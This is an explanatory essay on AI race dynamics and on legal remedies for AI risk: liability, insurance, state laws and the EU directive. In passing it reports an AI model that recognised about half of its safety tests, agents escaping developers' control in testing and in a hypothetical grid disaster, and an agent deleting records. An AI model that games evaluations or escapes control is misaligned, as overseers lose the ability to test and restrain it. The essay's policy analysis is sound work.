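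Testing creates a similar temptation to wait. In Choi and colleagues' model, two developers with similar technology can each release now or run private tests and release later. If private tests reveal little, watching a rival's release is a better way for a developer to learn whether its own product is safe. Each may hold back, hoping the other will go first, even when their joint profits would be highest if both released immediately. Competition can cause too much delay as well as too little. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the companies go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the danger is high enough, neither would release early even if they coordinated.

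Developers have a better reason to pay for research when it improves their own products. Anthropic gained directly from its cheaper misuse filters, which reduced its computing costs and annoyed fewer customers. A company gains much less from funding research on how to verify that a rival has slowed down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop verification tools. In their letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they said that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

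### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also moved technical staff to safety and security work.

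Amodei called the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate the group considers slightly too low. Both claims can be true because one model will arrive six weeks late while research continues at the company and its rivals.

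| Measure | How much later AI fully automates AI research | How much later AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| The waiting period is 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a future law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also the AI Futures Project's median estimates, and they assume the waiting periods continue as AI takes over more of the research. They come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that limiting the use of AI in research matters more than postponing one training run.

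The delay is evidence against the simplest race model, in which no company ever slows down alone, but it does not prove that Anthropic acted out of conviction. If the delay cost $2 billion, it would still benefit the shareholders of a company worth $1.3 trillion if it reduced the chance of ruin by more than about 1 in 650. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could easily believe that it did, but one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 could not, because removing the whole risk would be worth only $130 million to shareholders. The decision therefore suggests either that Anthropic's leaders think the danger is much greater than in Baker's example or that they care about more than the share price.

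The morning's 7% rise in Anthropic's shares had grown to 15.9% by the close, but index-fund purchases still make the reason unclear.

OpenAI has also slowed down at times, for example by pausing its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers could not tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of their tests. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. This is close to what the race models predict, since a company has more reason to be careless when a competitor is.

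The models may overstate how much ground a leader loses by slowing down, because followers learn from the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American ones so closely. If American companies delayed each release by another six months, Chinese companies would also wait longer for new systems to learn from. This effect would be weaker if only Anthropic slowed down, because Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

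A company that slows down can also hope that its rivals will do the same, but in the Chicago model they respond only to a commitment they believe. The best evidence that Anthropic's delay is real is its stock-market filing of October 26, in which, according to Tech Trenches, the company told investors that pretraining would start more than a month late. A false statement in the filing could bring legal penalties, but the filing doesn't let rivals check what Anthropic's computers are doing during the delay.

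## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Anthropic's statement to investors was somewhat credible because American law punishes companies that mislead their shareholders. Legislators can back safety promises with similar penalties. They can also use taxes, lawsuits, insurance, bans or treaties. A remedy that fixes one market failure may do nothing for another. For example, a warning label on petrol pumps would not have protected a child who breathed the lead from other people's cars.

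### Matching the remedy to the failure

Each remedy raises a different part of a company's private return to safety, so the results of the four checks show where to start.

| What the checks find | Remedy to try first | Lesson from the older cases |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot see the danger | Disclosure and independent tests | Tar scores misled smokers because nobody had compared them with disease |
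| Outsiders bear the harm | Liability, or a tax on the harm | Even informed drivers had no selfish reason to buy unleaded petrol |
| Claims come late or exceed the company's assets | Bonds or compulsory insurance | Oil-well bonds drove out producers that could not pay, while asbestos victims got a few cents on the dollar |
| The harm is spread over everyone | Standards or bans, and a treaty if the harm crosses borders | National bans removed lead, but CFCs needed the Montreal Protocol |
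| The safeguard annoys honest buyers | One rule for every seller, with exemptions for vetted users | Farmers would not pay extra for fertiliser that is hard to detonate |

Redoing the sum after choosing a remedy shows whether the company would now gain by acting, since raising one term may not be enough. In the first example, the $5 smoke filter returned only $2.70 to the stove company, and it would have returned only $4.80 under full liability paid nineteen years late. Suppose the government replaced the lawsuits with a tax on each unfiltered stove of $8, the neighbours' share of the harm. Fitting the filter would then gain the company $2 through sales and save it $8 in tax, so the company would fit it.

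The tax works because the government collects it at the time of sale, but somebody has to know in advance that the smoke will do $8 of harm, whereas a court can wait until the harm has happened. The choice between remedies depends largely on who knows the amount of harm and when they know it.

### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for deciding whether to make companies pay for harm afterwards or set rules beforehand.

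- Who knows more about the danger and the cost of preventing it? If the company does, liability lets it use that knowledge. If the government does, a rule may work better.
- Could the company pay for the harm?
- Would anyone sue? Victims may not know who hurt them, or may each have lost too little to hire a lawyer.
- How much does each system cost to run? Courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while inspectors have to visit careful companies too.

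In one hypothetical case, a clinic's AI scheduling agent deletes a neighbouring laboratory's records, which cost $300,000 to restore. In another, AI agents escape a developer's control and disable power grids in several countries, causing $5 trillion of damage.

| Test | Deleted records | Disabled power grids |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer and the clinic | The developer knows the model best, but governments may know more about the grids |
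| Could the developer pay? | Yes | No. A company worth $1 trillion could pay a fifth at most |
| Would anyone sue? | Probably, if the agent left a record of what it did | Perhaps, if the courts were still working |
| What would it cost to run? | One lawsuit if the accident happens | Inspecting a handful of developers, which is cheap compared with the loss |
| Better remedy | Liability | Rules that apply before release |

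In the second case, the developer still knows more than the regulator in some respects, which makes regulation harder. An official who knows less than the company may demand useless precautions and miss important ones. Reporting rules like those Casper and colleagues propose can narrow this gap.

Shavell also modelled using both systems together and found that this is generally better than relying on one. For example, suppose two companies can each take a basic precaution that costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm. Each can then add a second precaution for $2.5 million, which prevents a further $12 million of harm at the riskier company but only $2 million at the safer one. The regulator cannot tell which company is which. Courts make each company pay for a quarter of the harm it does.

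| Policy | What the safer company does | What the riskier company does | Harm prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Nothing | Both precautions | $11.5 million |
| A rule requiring the basic precaution | Basic | Basic | $4 million |
| A rule requiring both precautions | Both | Both | $13 million |
| The basic rule plus liability | Basic | Both | $13.5 million |

The rule sets a minimum for companies that do not fear lawsuits, and liability pushes the riskier company to exceed that minimum, using knowledge the regulator lacks.

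### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Someone injured by an AI system in the United States usually has to prove that the developer was careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024) that this is difficult because the victim must point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not count "don't build the system" as one. If nobody knows how to make a model reliable, its developer may have taken every reasonable precaution and owe nothing.

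Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat training and releasing unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable, as companies that use explosives already are. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) makes the same proposal in response to the Hugging Face break-in, and adds that strict liability would spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally reserved this category for activities that threaten injury or property damage, so data theft may not qualify.

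Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends the ordinary negligence rule, partly because it takes more account of a product's benefits to people other than its maker. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring $400 million of benefits to everyone else, and do $200 million of harm despite all reasonable care. Strict liability would leave the developer with a $100 million loss, so it would not release the model, even though the release would make society $300 million better off. The developer would release it under negligence, but it would also do so if everyone else gained only $50 million and the release made society $50 million worse off. The choice between the two rules depends on whether the benefits that developers cannot charge for are larger than the harms that care cannot prevent. They may well be for a useful chatbot, but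 this is much harder to believe of a system that its own makers think could escape their control.

Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law to help victims. When a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. That would remove much of the practical difficulty Weil describes, though a careful developer could still win.

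### Charging for near misses

Strict liability does not help if the harm is more than the company can pay for or leaves nobody able to sue. Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation. A developer that caused a small accident would then also pay for having risked a related catastrophe.

Baker's example of a $5 trillion disaster with a 1-in-10,000 chance shows how large these payments might be. The company could pay at most $400 billion, leaving $4.6 trillion that no court could collect. With a 1-in-10,000 chance, that is an expected loss of $460 million. Suppose the same weakness has a 1-in-20 chance of causing a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. To supply the missing incentive, the court would have to add twenty times $460 million, or $9.2 billion, to the damages for the smaller accident.

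That is 460 times the victims' loss. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and existing law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil acknowledges that the proposal would probably need legislation. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries would have to guess how closely a small accident is related to a disaster, and that a developer might find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on good engineers.

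Weil accepts that the proposal also depends on small accidents coming first. If the chance of a related small accident were 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would have to be $460 billion, more than the company could pay. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only if the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. Isolating a test environment more securely might meet that condition, but a filter that stops a model from filling in police forms would not.

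### Spreading the bill across the industry

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a disaster costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Suppose the damage is $1 trillion and the responsible company pays $400 billion before it fails. Four rivals with risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would split the remaining $600 billion in proportion to their scores, owing $240 billion, $180 billion, $120 billion and $60 billion.

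Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others and share its safety tools with them. The company with the highest score would expect to lose $24 million from a 1-in-10,000 chance of this disaster, so it might spend $5 million to help a careless rival improve. Friedman thinks companies might agree on common safety practices and outside audits, and suggests protecting such agreements from antitrust law.

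The risk score is the weak point. Friedman suggests basing it on inputs such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect a developer's size. A company that doubled its safety staff would owe as much as before, and it could reduce its share only by shrinking.

American nuclear power once had the same problem. As Trout describes, the government promised to cover each plant's extreme losses and charged a fee for this, calculated by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. After building the plant, an operator could not lower the fee by running it more safely.

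Trout's own plan is in effect a tax meant to reflect risk. Before each large training run, developers would pay the government a fee equal to the expected cost of the disasters that no insurer could cover. A 1-in-10,000 chance of $5 trillion of damage would mean a fee of $500 million, and a precaution that halved the chance would immediately save the developer $250 million. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee does not depend on a small accident happening first.

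The estimate of risk would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, experts would also predict one another's answers and would earn more for choosing an answer that proves more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts choose "1 in 1,000" but the group predicted only 20%, those who chose it earn a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer usually has the best chance of earning the bonus.

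This method can draw out what experts believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong. If their estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the fee could be anything from $5 billion to $5 million. Developers would also have a motive to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a company's own answer when setting its fee.

The fees could help pay for safety research. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions to it. If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, of which the government adds $20 million. If one developer gives the whole $5 million, the government adds nothing. More of the matching money therefore goes to projects that many developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave the others to fund.

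### When insurers reduce risk and when they only price it

Insurance could make an AI developer more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. It makes the developer more careful only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh this effect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when they do. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.)

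Car insurers are an encouraging example. They paid for crash tests before the US government had its own, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Cyber insurers have a more mixed record. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet that year American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 cents for each dollar of premiums. Their premiums comfortably covered the total risk, but that does not show that they charged careful customers less than careless ones. Some insurers also helped customers by hiring lawyers who kept damaging findings from coming out, which reduces liability without reducing the danger.

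Trout concludes that insurers do most to prevent harm when they cover a few large customers, when claims arrive soon, and when the law on who must pay is strict and clear. Asbestos met none of these conditions. It involved thousands of companies, claims took decades to arrive, and there were disputes over which year's insurer should pay. Frontier AI has few developers, but the law on who must pay for the harm it causes is unsettled. Trout's argument also applies only to accidents, and insurers cannot do much about people who use AI to cause harm on purpose.

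American nuclear power is the closest precedent. In the 1950s, electricity companies mostly refused to build reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance and limited what each company could owe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the two layers together at $15.5 billion, which a 5% surcharge would raise to a little over $16 billion. If damages exceeded that, Congress would decide whether to provide more.

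The system worked well in the one serious American accident it has faced. After the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half the $140 million of private cover then available.

Some evidence also suggests that the insurers understood the danger. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout cites a later review of actual accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers inspect each site and charge more for poorly run ones, and their surcharges tend to match the findings of official inspectors. This suggests that they can tell safe plants from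 dangerous ones, but it does not show how much safer the surcharges made the plants, because government inspectors also work on site.

Price-Anderson still leaves some harms too large to pay for. A disaster costing $200 billion would be more than twelve times the size of the pool, and the legal limit on liability would protect the plant's owner from much of the rest. The limit helped create the nuclear industry, but it also moved part of the risk from shareholders to the public.

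### An insurance rule for frontier developers

Trout compares two ways of requiring insurance for AI. The weaker one would make many businesses carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, but would let insurers exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurance company that they own. A captive gains nothing by challenging its owner, so the requirement would change very little.

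The stronger version would apply only to the few leading developers and only to named catastrophes. It would require at least $2 billion of cover and bar captive insurers. Ordinary insurers probably would not sell that much. Trout's conversations with them suggest that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for 6% to 10% of the maximum payout per year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout therefore wants the developers to form a jointly owned insurer, under the threat that the government will organise a more expensive one if they don't.

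Even the stronger version would cover only 0.04% of a $5 trillion disaster. Trout doubts that any company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and notes that the largest technology companies could already pay that much themselves. Compulsory insurance would therefore add little to the amount a giant company could pay for harm. As with the oil-well bonds, the benefit would be giving an outsider with money at stake a reason to inspect the company early. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that insurers could still require particular precautions, much as cyber insurers require a second login step, and charge more for riskier kinds of work.

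For now, insurers are mostly trying to avoid covering AI. In January 2026 the body that writes standard American policy forms published wording that excludes generative AI from general business cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026) reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-year, though few policies contain them yet. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes one insurer's "absolute" exclusion, which applies to any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI.

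Life insurers made a similar choice when they refused to cover asbestos workers, and it did nothing to reduce the dust. An exclusion may have more effect on AI. A hospital that loses its cover for AI mistakes has to bear the losses itself, so it may demand better evidence from its supplier or keep a doctor in charge of prescriptions. But the exclusion does not help someone the hospital's AI system injures if the hospital cannot pay.

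### What the law required at the end of 2026

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly, including by making misleading statements about safety, and created a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community at large. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

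A state can sue when individual victims have too little reason to, which addresses one of Shavell's four tests. But the penalties could be tiny. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. The court might count far more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

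Three state laws deal mainly with what outsiders can learn. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report dangers and requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of these laws sets a level of safety that models must meet. California's law also focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as the risk of a single event killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage, so a false tip to the police would not count.

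The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no standards for the audits. The accord could still have some legal effect, because California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the company's public statements about safety, and a company that announced an audit and never had one done might face a similar claim.

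The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless, and a court may presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost personal data. It does not cover a business's financial losses, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. In most countries, a developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the fault when it sold the product.

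| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | Victims have little reason to sue | It comes after the accident, and fines may be small |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Outsiders cannot see the danger | Minor accidents, and incidents the developer never notices |
| SB 315 | Nobody checks developers' claims | No audits until 2028 |
| White House accord | Nobody checks developers' claims | Companies can break it without a set penalty |
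| EU directive | Injured people cannot prove carelessness | Business losses, undiscoverable faults, and harm larger than the company |

None of these measures makes developers insure against a catastrophe or commits the United States and China to a common limit. The largest gap is therefore the one the checks revealed for loss of control, where the harm would be global and no company could pay for it.

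### How remedies go wrong

A weak rule can leave people less safe than no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it, such as a company that turns a language model into a medical assistant. Suppose that without regulation the developer brings safety to 6 on a scale of 10 and the specialist raises it to 7. The government then requires the specialist to reach 6.5. The developer knows that the specialist must now make up any shortfall, so it stops at 4. The specialist does just enough to comply, and safety falls from 7 to 6.5. In the model, a strong enough standard that applies to both companies avoids this, and can benefit both, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

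Liability can also drive useful products off the market. When lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine multiplied in the 1980s, several American makers stopped producing it, although it prevented far more harm than it caused. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. A similar fund might suit AI products that benefit many people who do not pay for them, as long as the tax is higher for more dangerous models.

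Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself, and another developer might conclude that it is safer not to search its records. American aviation partly solves this problem by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA. A similar rule for AI could reduce fines for incidents that a developer finds and reports, and raise them for those it conceals, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

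Dean Ball, whose $5 trillion example Baker used, would rather rely more on contracts, in which a developer and its customer agree in advance who will pay for which failures. Contracts suit a travel agency whose chatbot makes a wrong booking, since both sides understand the business better than a jury would. They offer little to outsiders, because Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI about stray agents, and a developer can't sign one with everyone a runaway system might harm. Coase's condition that transaction costs be low applies to AI contracts as much as to bargaining over cattle and crops.

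Rules can also protect large companies from competition. A $5 million audit costs a developer with $50 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but it costs a developer with $50 million in revenue 10%. Applying the state laws mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue avoids this problem, but a smaller company could then release a dangerous open-weight model. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company, though someone would first have to test the model.

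### Signs that a remedy is working

Legislators have to judge these remedies by signs that appear before any catastrophe. Counting catastrophes would not show whether a rule works, because several years would probably pass without one even under a useless rule. There are also too few frontier developers for the kind of comparison that Boomhower made among thousands of oil producers.

One sign of whether a reporting rule works is how quickly incidents are discovered. This delay is easier to interpret than the number of reports, which rises both when accidents become more common and when companies look harder for them. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip and another nine to tell the police. If the usual gap between an incident and its discovery falls from months to days, monitoring has improved. But a deadline that starts only when the developer learns of an incident gives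 it no reason to learn sooner, so regulators should record the dates of both the incident and its discovery. They should also record who found the problem, because the rule is failing if victims and journalists keep finding incidents before developers do.

Insurance premiums can also show whether a remedy is working. If two developers of the same size pay the same premium although only one isolates its test systems, their insurer is charging for risk without rewarding that precaution. If the careful developer pays $120 million a year and the other pays $200 million, the other could save up to $80 million a year by taking precautions. Someone should still check that the discounts go to precautions that reduce accidents. Insurers could reward well-written safety plans that do little to prevent accidents, just as smokers once chose cigarettes with low tar scores that were no safer.

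The most direct evidence that a remedy works would be a release that a developer delayed, changed or cancelled because of what an auditor, insurer or regulator found. Companies also delay products for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, so an auditor should record its objections before the planned release date and publish them later, along with what the company changed. If several years of audits never change a release, either the models were already safe enough or the auditors have no real power. Having a second team test the same models would help show which.
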